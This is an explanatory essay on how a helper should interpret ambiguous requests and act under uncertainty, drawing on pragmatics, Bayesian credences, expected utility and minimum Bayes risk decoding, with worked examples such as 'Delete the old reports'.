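# Interpreting a Request and Deciding What to Do: Action When the Meaning Is Uncertain

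## Requests, readings and credences

A request is an attempt by one party, the speaker, to get another, the helper, to do something. The helper may be a colleague, a robot or a computer program. Philosophers of language class both requests and commands as directives, because the speaker wants an act rather than agreement that something is true. Few directives describe the act in full, so the helper has to work out what the speaker meant as well as choose what to do. These usually feel like one task because the speaker could only have meant one thing. They become separate tasks when the speaker could have meant several things and the helper cannot be sure which.

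A reading of a request is one definite thing the speaker may have meant. Suppose a speaker tells a helper in an office, "Delete the old reports." The speaker may mean every report from past years, including the signed final versions (the broad reading), or only the drafts that later versions have replaced (the narrow reading). The helper, knowing the office and the speaker, gives the broad reading a probability of 0.7 and the narrow one 0.3, so the broad reading is the most probable reading. Decision theorists call such numbers credences. The course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that a credence of 1 is certainty that something is so, 0 is certainty that it is not, and the credences over all the possibilities have to add up to 1.

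### What a request can leave open

Whether a sentence leaves anything open depends on the situation as much as on the words. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had people imagine a friend in a small kitchen who calls out, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The request is clear if the kitchen has one cabinet, but if it has two or three, the helper has to guess which one the friend means. The researchers call this uncertainty about reference. They also wrote requests that were uncertain in manner (how the speaker wants the task done) and in deadline (when it must be done by).

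Requests also often leave out scope, or how much to do. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied instructions to AI programs that maintain software systems. They count an instruction as underspecified when it leaves out the operation, the object or the extent of the job. Phrases like "the old one" or "the stale config" can match several things, and a person who asks for a clean-up may have one file in mind or a whole directory. The office request "List top customers", an example from Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *LHAW*, doesn't specify how many customers to list or whether "top" means by revenue.

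Speakers leave some limits unstated because the limits seem too obvious to mention. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) give the example "Delete old documents to free up space", which they take to exclude active projects and files without backups. A helper who deletes the largest old files frees the most space but may destroy work that nobody can replace. People can disagree about which limits are obvious. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if two independent experts agreed that people generally share the hidden requirement. This seems the right sort of test, because a limit is part of what the speaker meant only if the speaker could reasonably count on the helper to supply it.

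Missing limits are easy to overlook because the helper can still finish the job, whereas a missing goal tends to leave the work unfinished. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 48 computer tasks after blurring or removing the goal, the background information or the constraints. When the goal was unclear, the agents' completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions. When the constraints were unclear, it was only 2.1 points lower, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0 points. Part of that fall comes from the scoring, which held agents to the original constraints even when nobody had told them what those were.

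Pu and colleagues also distinguish a request with several valid readings, each of which would yield a complete answer, from a request that lacks some information the helper needs. For assigning credences, the difference is mostly one of degree. "Send the report to the team" has two readings if the company has two teams and forty if it has forty. With forty, no single reading deserves much credence unless the helper knows more about the speaker.

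"Delete the old reports" is open in most of these ways. The speaker has not said how old a report must be, whether to empty the bin afterwards, whether to wait until the audit ends, or which files to keep. The broad and narrow readings simplify this by differing only in which files the speaker wants deleted.

### What the words say and what the speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a speaker's words literally mean from what the speaker conveys by using them, and this distinction explains why a helper in doubt cannot simply fall back on the literal meaning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006), you invite someone to lunch and they answer, "I have a one o'clock class I'm not prepared for." They have told you they are not coming, though no sentence they uttered has that meaning. You work it out by assuming that they are cooperating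 in the conversation and that their remark is therefore relevant to your invitation. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature.

The encyclopedia entry distinguishes implicature, which is what a speaker conveys beyond the sentence, from the facts a hearer needs before the sentence has definite content, such as what a vague word covers or which thing a phrase refers to. The request "Delete the old reports" can involve both. "Old" is vague, so a helper who resolves to do exactly what the words say still does not know which files to select. An unspoken "but leave anything under audit" is an implicature. Under Grice's test, the speaker can cancel it without contradiction by saying "Delete the old reports, including the ones under audit."

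Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, call the difference between what a speaker said and what they meant an "inferential gap". The helper has to infer what the speaker meant from the sentence and other evidence, such as who is speaking, what they know, what they are trying to get done, and where they are looking.

### From words to credences

Bayes' rule is the standard way to turn such evidence into credences. The helper starts with how plausible each reading was before the speaker said anything, which is its prior probability. The helper then asks how likely this speaker would be to use these words if that reading were the one they meant, and multiplies the two numbers. Dividing each product by the total makes the results add up to 1:

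credence in a reading = (prior × chance of these words, given that reading) ÷ (the sum of the same products over all readings)

Suppose people in the office clear out drafts more often than signed reports, so the helper starts with a credence of 0.6 in the narrow reading and 0.4 in the broad one. But a speaker who wants only the drafts gone will usually say "drafts". The helper guesses that such a speaker would say "Delete the old reports" 10% of the time, and that a speaker who wants everything from past years gone would say it 35% of the time.

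| | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Chance of these words, given the reading | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Credence (product ÷ 0.20) | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The wording outweighs the prior here. The inputs are invented, and a real helper could only estimate them roughly, but the calculation shows what the 0.7 depends on.

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives one account of where the chance of the words comes from, meaning the probability that a speaker who wanted a particular thing would use those words. In this model, the speaker chooses words by imagining how a literal-minded hearer would take them. For example, a speaker may use one word to get a helper to pick a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. The speaker says "blue", which literally fits the blue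 square and the blue circle equally well. A speaker who wanted the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. In the simplest version of the model, that speaker says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third of the time. A speaker who wanted the blue square says "blue" half the time, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. With equal priors, hearing "blue" therefore gives the blue square a credence of 0.6 and the circle 0.4. In the office example, the speaker's failure to say "drafts" is evidence in the same way.

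A strong enough prior can reverse the result. Scontras and colleagues point out that a helper who already expected the speaker to want the circle may still settle on the circle after hearing "blue". With the numbers above, this happens when the prior for the circle is over 0.6.

An interpreter has to estimate how likely this particular speaker was to choose those words for each possible meaning. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, gave people ambiguous messages in a game much like the one with the coloured shapes and told them that the sender was either another adult or a four-year-old. People were much more likely to reason from the words the sender could have used but didn't when they thought the sender was an adult, and more likely to take the message literally when they thought it came from a child. This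 was only a tendency, as participants differed a good deal.

The best interpretation of a request also depends on what the speaker knows. In one of Bohn and Frank's experiments, a cartoon animal stood between two tables, one with a single object and the other with the same object plus a new one. The animal turned to the table with two objects and asked for something by a made-up name. The new object was the better guess, because the animal could have asked for the other one more clearly by turning to the table that held nothing else. Participants chose the new object 67% of the time. When a barrier hid the single-object table from the animal, that reasoning no longer applied, and participants chose the new object 51% of the time, which is chance.

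With the same sentence and folder, the result changes if the speaker in the office calls every document a "report", including drafts, and would use those words 35% of the time under either reading. The words then give no evidence about which reading is right, so the helper's credence in the narrow reading is just its prior, 0.6.

People are good at using background knowledge to fill in a short message. In an experiment by Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, people watched readings from four simulated drones while a voice assistant gave alerts such as "battery low" without naming the drone. Going by the message alone would have led to a correct choice 29.0% of the time. After a briefing on some of the problems to come, people's first click was correct 92.7% of the time, though the briefing may not fully explain this because they could also read the numbers on the screen.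 It is less certain that hearers reason as the full model describes, by imagining a speaker who weighs up alternative words. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* reports that in one-off online games, the prior combined with a simple literal fit between word and object predicted people's answers at least as well as the full model did. The two accounts differ on how finely people estimate the chance of the words, but both multiply that chance by a prior.

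### Two questions

The resulting credences show what was probably meant, as well as the evidence allows, but they do not yet settle what should be done. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recommends treating what to believe and how to act on one's beliefs and goals as separate questions, and the same separation applies to requests.

Some engineers build machines that infer what a person wants in one step and choose what to do in another. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for puzzles in which a person might say, "Can you pass me the red key?" when several keys are red. One procedure applies Bayes' rule to the person's words and movements to calculate a probability for each goal they might have. Another uses those probabilities to choose the assistant's next move.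 The researchers discuss how to act while the goal is still uncertain only after they have finished with the inference.

Their assistant picks the move with the lowest expected cost, which is a version of the usual answer in decision theory. That answer also requires payoffs, numbers for how good an action's result is for the speaker's purposes if a given reading is the true one. An action's expected utility is the sum of its payoffs under each reading, each multiplied by the credence in that reading. The standard advice is to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

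The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it has a payoff of 5 in any weather, since you stay dry but have to carry it. Leaving it has a payoff of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. This is less than 5, so you should take the umbrella. The word "expected" is slightly misleading, because 4 is an average weighted by probability, and anyone who leaves the umbrella will actually get 0 or 10.

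The sizes of the payoffs matter as well as their order. Suppose carrying the umbrella is worth 4, getting wet 2 and staying dry without it 8. The ranking of the three outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now comes out ahead, at 4.4 to 4. Similarly, a helper who knows that the speaker would rather lose a few drafts than a signed report also needs some idea of how strong that preference is, which the credences of 0.7 and 0.3 don't provide.

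## What counts as the best interpretation of a request

People use "best interpretation" for at least four things: the reading the speaker most probably intended (the one with the highest credence), the one a reasonable hearer would take, the one that makes the speaker seem most rational, and the one that best fits the speaker's purpose. These are usually the same reading, so the phrase rarely causes trouble.

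### Four answers to one request

Suppose a speaker says, "Book the usual room for Friday's meeting." Four rooms could fit the description.

| Room | Seats | Why it might be "the usual room" |
|---|---|---|
| Oak | 10 | The team has met there on most Fridays for a year |
| Elm | 8 | The speaker uses it for most other meetings |
| Ash | 14 | The team moves there when it has guests |
| Hall | 40 | The company holds its large meetings there |

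The helper has also learned three things by chance that the two of them haven't discussed. The speaker's calendar has "Elm" written under Friday. The speaker expects twelve people. Five more accepted this morning without the speaker noticing, so the real number is seventeen.

The speaker most probably intended Elm. The helper knows that this speaker rarely checks how many people a room holds, so the calendar note is stronger evidence than the guest list. Interpretation in this sense uses all of the helper's evidence, whatever its source.

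A reasonable hearer would take the speaker to mean Oak, because the team nearly always meets there. Leth (2019), in *Utterance Interpretation and Actual Intentions*, calls this the most reasonable meaning and argues that it depends only on publicly available cues, such as the words, gestures, earlier remarks and shared background. The calendar doesn't count, because the speaker didn't know the helper had seen it. Leth thinks people rely on this meaning when they hold each other responsible for what they said. If the speaker complains about getting Oak, the helper can reply that anyone would have understood the request that way. The most reasonable meaning is usually also the best guess about the speaker's intention, but here the two differ because the helper has private information from the calendar.

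Ash is the reading that makes the speaker most rational. Someone who expects twelve people and is thinking clearly would ask for the smallest room that seats twelve, which is Ash. Philosophers call the preference for such readings interpretive charity. It is sensible, since people mostly ask for things that make sense given what they believe and want. But in *Felicitous Underspecification*, a review of a book by Jeffrey King, the philosopher Ray Buchanan (2024) warns against treating it as a rule. If a reading makes the speaker look more cooperative or informative, that is only one piece of evidence, and other evidence about the speaker can defeat it. This speaker has squeezed too many people into small rooms before. The credences already reflect the speaker's good sense, or lack of it, so a helper who then leaned towards Ash out of charity would be counting it twice.

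The Hall best fits the speaker's purpose, which is to seat everyone who comes. Charity depends on what the speaker believes, whereas fit with the purpose depends on the facts, including those the speaker has missed. Buchanan points out that a reading of a statement may best answer the question people are discussing without being what the speaker meant, because what a speaker means depends on the speaker's own intentions. The same is true of requests. The Hall may well be the right room to book, but it is still very unlikely that the speaker meant it.

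### Three problems with "most probable"

The most probable reading has problems as a guide for a helper, even before considering the consequences of a mistake. It seems the safest of the four senses because it is based on all the evidence and has a probability attached.

One problem is that the most probable reading depends on how the helper counts readings. Take "Delete the old reports" again, with credences of 0.7 in the broad reading (everything from past years) and 0.3 in the narrow one (only the replaced drafts). "Past years" could mean before this calendar year, before this financial year, or more than twelve months ago. If the helper lists these separately, with credences of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, the narrow reading becomes the most probable, even though the helper has learned nothing new about the speaker. If the office filed no reports between the three cut-off dates, all three versions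 of the broad reading cover the same files.

The helper could split the narrow reading too, say by whether it covers drafts that went to clients. If each half has a credence of 0.15, two of the broad versions are again the most probable. The helper could keep splitting readings this way for almost any request. The natural fix is to list two readings separately only when they call for different actions. This is reasonable, but the helper then has to think about actions before saying which reading is the most probable. Expected utility avoids the problem because the credences of parts with the same payoffs add up again.

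Another problem is that the most probable reading of a long request can be quite improbable. Suppose a request leaves ten things open, each with two possibilities, and the helper is 90% sure about each. If the ten are independent, the chance of being right about all of them is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That reading is still by far the most probable of the 1,024 possible ones. The ten readings that differ from it in just one place each have a chance of about 4%, but together they come to 39%, so the helper is more likely to have exactly one thing wrong than to have everything right.

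Ten guesses is a plausible number. Parikh (2000) points out in *Communication, Meaning, and Interpretation* that a hearer of "Mary had a little lamb" has to work out what each of the five words stands for, as well as how the sentence fits together. The assumption that the guesses are independent is more doubtful. If the helper's ten guesses are always either all right or all wrong, the chance of getting them all right is 90%, but if exactly one is always wrong, the chance is zero. So a helper who feels fairly sure of each guess can't tell from that alone how sure to be of the whole interpretation.

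Finally, the most probable reading of a whole request can include an improbable reading of one part. Suppose a speaker says "Give Kim the report" in an office with two Kims. Kim in accounts would want the audit report, and Kim in sales would want either the March forecast or the April one. The helper's credences are as follows.

| | Audit report | March forecast | April forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
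| Kim in accounts | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Kim in sales | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The most probable reading of the whole request is that Kim in accounts should get the audit report, even though the speaker more probably meant Kim in sales. Settling each word separately is no better. The helper would choose Kim in sales and the audit report, each the most probable on its own, and take the audit report to Kim in sales, which the speaker certainly didn't mean. Whether to go by the whole reading or by one part depends on what the helper has to do next. A helper who only has to choose which floor to walk to only needs to work out which Kim the speaker meant.

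### Parikh's principle and Benz's objection

Prashant Parikh, who applies game theory to language, has nevertheless argued that hearers should resolve an ambiguity in favour of the more probable reading. His main example is the sentence "Every ten minutes a man gets mugged in New York." This could mean that some man gets mugged each time, or that the same man gets mugged every time. Parikh gives the first reading a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The speaker and hearer each get a payoff of 10 if the hearer understands correctly and −10 if not. The speaker can also use a longer, unambiguous sentence, such as one that begins "Every ten minutes a particular man". The hearer always understands this correctly, but the payoff is only 7 because it takes more effort.

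Parikh then looks for pairs of habits that are stable, in the sense that neither party would gain by changing their own habit alone. (Game theorists call these Nash equilibria.) There are two:

- The speaker uses the short sentence for the likely meaning and spells out the unlikely one, and the hearer takes the short sentence in its likely sense. The average payoff is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7.
- The speaker uses the short sentence for the unlikely meaning and spells out the likely one, and the hearer takes the short sentence in its unlikely sense. The average payoff is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3.

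Both parties do better with the first pair, so Parikh concludes that they can choose it "with certainty". If both keep to that pair of habits, the short sentence never has the unlikely meaning, because a speaker who meant the same man would have said so. The hearer therefore no longer runs a 10% risk of being wrong. This certainty depends on each party trusting the other to have reasoned the same way with roughly the same numbers.

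The linguist Anton Benz thinks people do not, and should not, have that much trust. In the main counterexample in his *Outline of the Foundations for a Theory of Implicatures* (2009), John regularly sees two doctors, A and B, and sees A more often. Someone tells the helper that John has a doctor's appointment at 4pm and would like a lift afterwards. The payoffs have the same pattern as Parikh's: 100 for going to the right practice, −100 for going to the wrong one, and 99 if the speaker takes the trouble to name the doctor. The message clearly leaves open which practice John is at, and, as Benz says, the natural response is to ask. By Parikh's reasoning, however, the helper could be certain from the message that John is at A's practice.

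Benz explains this by allowing for noise, meaning that speakers sometimes choose their words for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. They may be in a hurry, for instance, or have forgotten that John has a second doctor. If the speaker might have left out B's name by accident, its absence is only weak evidence for A, so asking a quick question is better than guessing unless the helper is almost certain.

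Parikh (2019) responds in a footnote in a later book, *Communication and content*, accepting that two people sometimes settle on different equilibria and misunderstand each other, and that this often leads to a request for clarification. This doesn't quite meet the objection. Benz's helper asks before anything has gone wrong, because the more probable reading isn't probable enough to justify driving somewhere on the strength of it. Hardly anyone would ask which man keeps getting mugged in New York, partly because the odd reading is close to absurd and partly because the hearer doesn't have to go anywhere.

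In the later book, Parikh also limits the principle, deriving the rule of choosing the most probable whole reading only for cases where the payoffs are symmetric, so that every correct reading is equally good and every mistake equally bad. In other cases, the hearer has to go by expected utility, and a less likely option can be the better choice, as van Rooij and Sevenster show for coordination games in general in *Different faces of Risky Speech*.

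Parikh discusses a conflict similar to the one over Kim, using an invented example with two words that each have three possible meanings. The most probable pair of meanings has a probability of 0.20. Another pair has a probability of 0.15 but is more coherent, because each of its meanings has a probability of 0.6 given the other, compared with 0.44 for the top pair. Parikh rules out such cases on the grounds that rational speakers' intentions would not produce them. Even if that is right, it does not help with Kim. The speaker means Kim in accounts if and only if the report is the audit report, so the most probable reading is perfectly coherent, but it still has a 60% chance of sending the helper to the wrong person.

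### Speakers with nothing definite in mind

In the cases so far, the speaker meant one particular reading, even if the helper couldn't be sure which. Sometimes there may be no fact about which reading the speaker meant. The philosopher Jeffrey King was surfing with his friend Glenn when he saw some other surfers getting incredible rides. "Those guys are good," he said. King (2024) explains in *Précis of felicitous underspecification* that he need not have had an exact group in mind. Several overlapping groups would have done equally well, and Glenn found nothing wrong with the remark. King calls this felicitous underspecification. The phrase "those guys" has a range of candidate meanings instead of a single one, and the conversation carries on without trouble.

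In the 2021 book that this article summarises, King says the speaker intends to rule out everything outside the range but is indifferent between the candidates inside it. According to Buchanan's review, King also requires that a competent, attentive and reasonable hearer could recognise the range. Depending on the question the two are trying to answer, the hearer may conclude that the remark is true of every candidate group, or only that it is true of at least one. Sometimes the choice between candidates makes no difference, and the hearer can pick any of them.

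Buchanan (2010) argued that speakers often mean something without meaning any one proposition (a claim that is either true or false). *Meaning underdetermines what is said, therefore utterances express many propositions* (Hodgson 2018) goes through the argument. An hour before a party, Chet tells Tim, "Every beer is in the bucket." He obviously doesn't mean every beer in the world, but he could mean every beer they bought at the shop, every beer they are going to serve, or every beer in the apartment. On what Buchanan calls the standard view, a speaker means a proposition, and the hearer has to grasp it to understand. Tim understands Chet, so there should be one proposition he had to grasp, but none of the three seems to be it. Chet couldn't reasonably have intended Tim to single one out, because nothing he said would have let Tim do so.

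Hodgson accepts most of this but replies that Chet means many propositions at once. Buchanan raises a similar difficulty for King. Suppose a remark has fifteen candidate meanings and the speaker can't expect the hearer to single out any one of them. It is then hard to see how the speaker could expect the hearer to arrive at the combination of all fifteen rather than the first twelve.

Philosophers disagree about how common these cases are. Roberts (2024), in *Anaphora resolution vs. supplementation*, argues that most of King's successful examples are not underspecified, because the expressions in them are anaphoric, meaning they refer back to something the context already supplies. At the other extreme, Stephen Schiffer holds that almost every utterance is vague, according to a summary of his paper in *On Stephen Neale's manuscript Silent Reference* (2017). The problem matters to a helper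 as long as some requests are like this, and it would be surprising if none were.

For example, Chet might tell Tim, "Put the beers in the bucket." Tim can normally do this without deciding whether Chet meant the beers in the apartment or the beers bought for the party, because they are the same bottles. Now suppose Chet also keeps an expensive beer in his bedroom that nobody bought for the party. If Chet never thought about that bottle, there may be no fact about whether he meant to include it, and then it makes little sense for Tim to be 60% sure that he did. Tim could ask, but Chet would then be deciding whether to include it rather than remembering what he had meant.

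The speaker may not have chosen a cut-off date for the old reports, since few people who say "old" have decided between the calendar year and the financial year. If so, the credences of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 in the three dates are about a choice the speaker never made.

### Deciding without a single best reading

When the question of what the speaker meant has no answer, a helper can often ask what the speaker would accept instead. Leth argues that hearers in ordinary conversation look for an interpretation the speaker will accept, and don't really care whether it matches an intention the speaker actually had. This may go too far as an account of conversation in general, since people sometimes want to know what a friend really meant, but it suits requests that leave something unspecified. Tim can estimate how likely Chet is to mind finding his expensive bottle in the ice, even if Chet has never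 thought about it.

"Best interpretation" can mean the most probable reading, as long as the helper says how finely they have divided the possibilities. It can also mean what a reasonable hearer would have understood, which is useful when people disagree about who was at fault for a mistake. To choose an action, a helper needs to estimate how probable the readings that call for different actions are, and how good or bad each action would be under each reading. The helper doesn't need to settle on one best interpretation in either sense. If the speaker had nothing definite in mind, the helper can estimate what the speaker would be likely to accept.

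People sometimes act on a request or remark without deciding what the speaker meant. Leth describes a Russian woman who joked to security staff at Minsk airport in 2016 that the TNT was in her bag. The staff detained her and searched her suitcase. On Leth's account, they didn't spend time working out whether she was serious, because the possible consequences were bad enough for them to act on a merely possible meaning.

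Tim has much less at stake, but he can decide the same way. If he leaves the expensive bottle in the bedroom, the party has one fewer beer, but if he puts it in the bucket, a guest may drink it. He can leave it where it is without deciding which beers Chet meant.

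## Why the most probable reading can be the wrong one to carry out

The helper in the office thinks "Delete the old reports" probably means everything from past years, but deleting everything would be a mistake. Suppose the helper must either permanently delete everything from past years (the broad reading) or delete only the drafts (the narrow reading). The payoffs are as follows.

| | Broad reading true | Narrow reading true |
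|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete everything from past years | 10 | −100 |
| Delete only the drafts | 4 | 10 |

Either action scores 10 if it is what the speaker wanted. Deleting only the drafts when the speaker wanted everything gone scores 4, because the helper has done part of the job and can do the rest later. Permanently deleting everything when the speaker wanted only the drafts gone scores −100, because nobody can get the signed reports back.

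With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, the expected utilities are:

- Delete everything: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = 7 − 30 = −23
- Delete only the drafts: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 2.8 + 3 = 5.8

So the helper should delete only the drafts, despite thinking that this reading is probably wrong. Acting on the reading doesn't require believing it. The helper still gives the broad reading a probability of 0.7, and can say so when reporting back.

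### How sure the helper has to be

Write p for the credence in the broad reading. Deleting everything has the higher expected utility when

10p − 100(1 − p) > 4p + 10(1 − p)

This simplifies to 116p > 110, so p has to be above about 0.948. The helper would need to be almost 95% sure that the speaker wanted everything gone.

The threshold depends only on how far each mistake scores below the best action, a shortfall decision theorists call regret. If the broad reading is true, deleting only the drafts scores 6 below the best action. If the narrow reading is true, deleting everything scores 110 below it. The threshold is 110 ÷ (110 + 6), which is 0.948 again. A helper can therefore skip the four payoffs and estimate how many times worse one mistake is than the other. If wrongly deleting everything were nine times as bad as wrongly keeping the signed reports, the threshold would be 0.9. If the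 two mistakes were equally bad, it would be 0.5, and the helper could act on the more probable reading.

A real helper may have good reason to doubt the numbers, but the answer here doesn't depend on their exact values. At a credence of 0.7, the −100 would have to rise above −4 before deleting everything became the better choice.

The general rule is still to choose the action with the highest expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies it to a mushroom that is probably a delicious paddy straw (credence 0.8) but may be a poisonous death cap (0.2). Eating it has a payoff of 1 if it is a paddy straw and −100 if it is a death cap, while going hungry has a payoff of −1 either way. The expected utility of eating it is −19.2, compared with −1 for going hungry, so going hungry is the better choice. The course text includes an exercise on why it isn't generally reasonable to choose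 the act with the best outcome in the most likely state. Someone who simply carries out the most probable reading of a request is following the same rule, with readings in place of states.

The rule doesn't always favour doing less. Gutmann (2025), in *Decision making under uncertainty*, describes a 70-year-old man who may have mild cognitive impairment. If he has it and does nothing, he will lose the equivalent of 14 healthy days over a year. A programme of training and lifestyle changes would prevent a quarter of that loss, or 3.5 days, but the burden of following it would be equivalent to losing about 0.7 of a day, whether or not he is impaired. On these figures, the programme is worthwhile once the probability of impairment passes about 0.21. A man with a 30% chance of being impaired should therefore follow it, even though he probably isn't impaired.

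Under this rule, the helper should sometimes risk the worst case. If the credence in the broad reading were 0.96, deleting everything would have an expected utility of 5.6, against 4.24 for deleting only the drafts, so the helper should delete everything despite a 4% chance of disaster. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example of how pure worst-case reasoning fails. A farmer's 100 sheep will die unless they get an antidote, but about one sheep in a thousand dies even with it. With or without the antidote, the worst possible outcome is that all the sheep die, so worst-case reasoning gives the farmer no reason to pay for the antidote.

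### When the two rules agree

Carrying out the most probable reading always has the highest expected utility if every mistake costs the same and the helper's only options are to carry out one reading or another. The proof is short. Number the readings and write pᵢ for the credence in reading i. Let B be the average payoff the helper would get by always carrying out the true reading, and let c be the cost of carrying out any other. If the helper carries out reading i, the chance of a mistake is 1 − pᵢ, so

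expected utility of carrying out reading i = B − c(1 − pᵢ)

B and c are the same whichever reading the helper chooses, so expected utility is highest for the most probable reading, the one with the highest pᵢ.

The office request doesn't meet the first condition, because one mistake has a loss of 6 and the other a loss of 110. It wouldn't meet the second condition either if the helper could do something else, such as move the files to a folder from which the speaker could restore them. The formula doesn't cover moving the files, because that carries out neither reading.

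In statistics, a loss function assigns a number to each mistake according to how bad it is. The proof uses zero-one loss, which treats all mistakes alike, and the best guess under it is the mode, or most probable value. Under other loss functions, other guesses are best. Suppose a speaker says, "Order lunch for the project group." This could mean the core team of 10 (credence 0.4), the 14 people who work on the project, including contractors (0.3), or all 30 people, including the client's staff (0.3).

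| What a wrong order costs | Best number of lunches | What this number is |
|---|---|---|
| The same for any wrong number | 10 | The mode |
| 1 for each lunch missing or left over | 14 | The median |
| The square of the difference | 17 | The mean (17.2), rounded |
| 3 for each lunch missing, 1 for each left over | 30 | The 75th percentile |

The median is the point at which adding another lunch stops being worthwhile. If the helper has 10 lunches, an extra one has a 0.4 probability of going to waste and a 0.6 probability of feeding somebody, so it is worth adding. The same is true of each extra lunch up to 14. After that, an extra lunch has a 0.7 probability of going to waste, so the helper stops.

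If leaving someone without lunch is three times as bad as wasting a lunch, the helper should order 30, although the speaker probably meant fewer. Each lunch after the fourteenth has a 0.3 chance of preventing a loss of 3 and a 0.7 chance of wasting 1, so its expected benefit is 0.9 and its expected loss is 0.7. Gutmann proves the general result that if each unit short costs a and each unit over costs b, the best guess is the number x for which the true value has a probability of a ÷ (a + b) of being x or less. The 0.948 threshold for deleting everything has the same form.

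Squaring the difference makes large mistakes count much more than small ones, so being 20 lunches short is a hundred times as bad as being 2 short. This pulls the order up towards 30, and the result is 17 lunches, which fits none of the three groups.

People who ask for a "best guess" rarely say whether they want, for example, the mean or the median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how much this can matter, using simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster, the expert, knew how the simulation worked and always gave the mean. Another, the pessimist, always predicted 0.05. The expert had a clearly lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. An equally well-informed forecaster who gave the median instead had an absolute error of 0.86. The expert knew as much as anyone could about the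 price, but gave the forecast suited to squared error rather than absolute error.

The chance of exactly guessing a quantity that can take any value, such as a length of time, is zero. To apply zero-one loss to such quantities, statisticians therefore count near misses as correct and shrink the allowed margin towards zero. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (2016) shows that the best guess then approaches the mode only under further conditions, contrary to what several textbooks say. The problem doesn't arise for most requests, which leave open a choice among separate options.

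### Other cases where the shortcut is safe

Even if mistakes differ in cost, a helper can safely carry out the most probable reading in several common situations:

- One action is best on every reading. If a speaker says, "Use the printer upstairs," and one of the two printers upstairs is broken, the helper should use the other one whichever the speaker meant.
- Mistakes are cheap to undo. Suppose the office backs up its files every night, so that wrongly deleting everything costs an hour of restoring files and has a payoff of 5 instead of −100. At a credence of 0.7, the expected utility of deleting everything is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5, which beats 5.8. This assumes that someone notices the mistake before the backup expires.
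- The credence is above the threshold. In the office without backups, that means above 0.948.

Schlüter, Nussbaum-Thom and Ney, in *On the relation of Bayes Risk, Word Error, and Word Posteriors in ASR*, give another condition, which comes from speech recognition. The most probable option is the best one if its probability is at least one half and the penalties for mistakes behave like distances. This means that mistaking A for B is as bad as mistaking B for A, and that the penalty for mistaking A for C is no greater than the penalties for mistaking A for B and B for C added together.

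Suppose you think there is at least a 50% chance that a friend is waiting at the station, and you want to be as close to them as possible. Going to a café a mile from the station instead puts you a mile further from your friend if they are at the station, and at most a mile closer if they are anywhere else. Because the chance that they are at the station is at least 50%, going to the café can't bring you closer on average.

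This may be why "more likely than not" feels like enough to act on. But distances are the same in both directions, and the two mistakes in the office are not equally bad. Mistaking the narrow reading for the broad one is about 18 times as bad as the reverse, so a credence of 0.7 in the broad reading is far too low to act on, even though it is well over one half.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Speech recognition and translation programs assign a probability to every sentence they might produce, and engineers have argued for decades about whether to pick the most probable one. Users mostly care how many words are wrong, and the most probable sentence doesn't always have the fewest expected errors. The alternative, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, usually takes a set of candidate sentences, treats each in turn as the correct one, and chooses the candidate that scores best on average. Goel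 and Byrne proposed it for speech recognition in 2000, and *Segmental Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Goel, Kumar and Byrne, 2004) describes it as an improvement on picking the most probable sentence. *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) applied it to translation. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) argued that the most probable translation can be "essentially arbitrary".

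Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence from several systems. For Nepali and Sinhala text unlike the training data, the 1,000 translations together covered less than 1% of the total probability on average. When probability is spread so thinly, a useless output can be the most probable one. Earlier research had found that the most probable translation was often a blank. MBR decoding avoids this because a blank is very unlike the other candidates and so gets a very low average score. On that Nepali and Sinhala text, MBR with 30 samples scored 26.0 on a measure of similarity to human translations, while the usual search for a highly probable translation scored 24.3. Between German and English, where there was far more training data, MBR scored lower, at 34.4 against 37.1. Eikema and Aziz also point out that picking the most probable output is a form of MBR decoding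 in which an exact match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, which is the zero-one loss of the proof above.

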